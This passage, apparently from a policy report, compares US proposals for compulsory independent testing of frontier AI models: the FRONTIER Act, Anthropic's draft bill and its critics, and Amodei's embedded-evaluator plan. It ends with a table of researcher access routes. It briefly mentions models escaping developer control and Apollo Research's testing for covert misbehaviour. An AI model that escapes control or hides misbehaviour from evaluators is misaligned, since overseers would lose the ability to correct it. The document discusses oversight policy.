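The chapter concentrates on four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An evaluator who wanted to study how a hiring model treats women would have to persuade the company that this was also a systemic risk.

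### Compulsory testing in US bills

The main US bill on outside testing is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte and five original cosponsors introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It draws on a broader draft that Obernolte released earlier (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

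Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent evaluators to test the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed such a provision in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version of the bill has nothing like it. Mendelsohn (2026) reported in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators have to agree on a bill, and both chambers have to pass it, by 5 January 2027.

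Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. It also calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators.

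The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker on this last point. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarised its main terms:

- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models.
- A developer could pay its evaluator, provided that the payment didn't depend on the result.
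- An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.
- To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

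### Critics of the Anthropic bill

Safety advocates objected to the rules on evaluators and the procedure for blocking a model. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. This seems likely, because a developer that has to buy an audit has an obvious reason to choose an undemanding auditor. The ban on payment by results wouldn't prevent this, since an auditor can try to please a client even without the promise of a bonus.

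The critics said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim, though, credited the bill with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on companies' security.

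Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a draft need not include everything, but thought this one was a bad place to start negotiating. Cimino also said the company would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, including state rules on third-party evaluation.

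### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced models. He would also give the government power to block risky training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the essay, unlike his company's October draft, treats federal law mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

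Amodei also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on state law and liability, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Without that liability, a developer could cite a lenient audit to defend itself against claims from people its model had hurt.

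The embedded evaluators would have much deeper access than any exemption from section 1201 could give them. Like employees, they could watch a model during training and internal use. Anthropic has already begun working with some. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for covert misbehaviour, argues that this access is essential. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), its paper on the subject, maintains that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing still holds.

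Access alone may not achieve much. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators could still lack resources, or that the company could ignore their findings when it makes decisions. It recommends that evaluators check specific safety claims the developer has made and report the results publicly. The evaluators would then have a definite question to answer, and readers could see which claims had failed.

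Critics disagree about whether the plan asks for too much or too little. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. Such critics suspect that Anthropic would benefit from rules it had written and could easily afford to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had attacked Amodei's earlier September essay for a different reason. He didn't trust the industry to police itself and argued for outside regulation.

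These critics are all wary because a developer shouldn't design its own inspection. That is a good reason to have someone else set the standards for evaluators, but it doesn't show that compulsory testing is a bad idea.

Government testers are one alternative to private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a new private industry. But it was commenting on a framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release and couldn't block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a duty to admit inspectors would do little without enough inspectors to finish on time.

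The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A law that requires a particular test could therefore create false confidence, which is one reason to let researchers with other methods examine the same systems.

None of these US proposals would do that for the graduate student testing a chatbot or the professor studying dialect. They concentrate on catastrophic risks and give access to professional evaluators. A narrow exemption for models on purchased devices could still be useful alongside them.

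### The four routes compared

The table uses Article 40 of the DSA as the example of an access duty, because outside researchers can apply under it themselves.

| Question | Archival exemption | Security exemption | Voluntary safe harbour | Access duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect? | Eligible libraries, archives and museums, which must bypass the lock only for preservation | Anyone doing good-faith security research | Anyone who meets the company's conditions | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted |
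| Do they need a copy? | Yes | They need a lawfully acquired device, or authorisation from the computer's owner or operator | No | No |
| Can the provider refuse? | It can't veto the bypass, but it needn't supply a copy | Not for a purchased device; yes for its own servers | Yes, by not making the promise | No, but it can ask the regulator to change the request |
| What limits sharing? | Games stay on the premises; other software may have one remote user per owned copy | Ordinary copyright law, and a ban on uses that facilitate infringement | Usually privacy rules and a duty to report flaws to the company | Data stays under the approved security arrangements; results must be public |
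| What limits commercial use? | No purpose of commercial advantage | No express ban, but security research must be the only purpose | Depends on the company's terms | Researchers must be independent of commercial interests |
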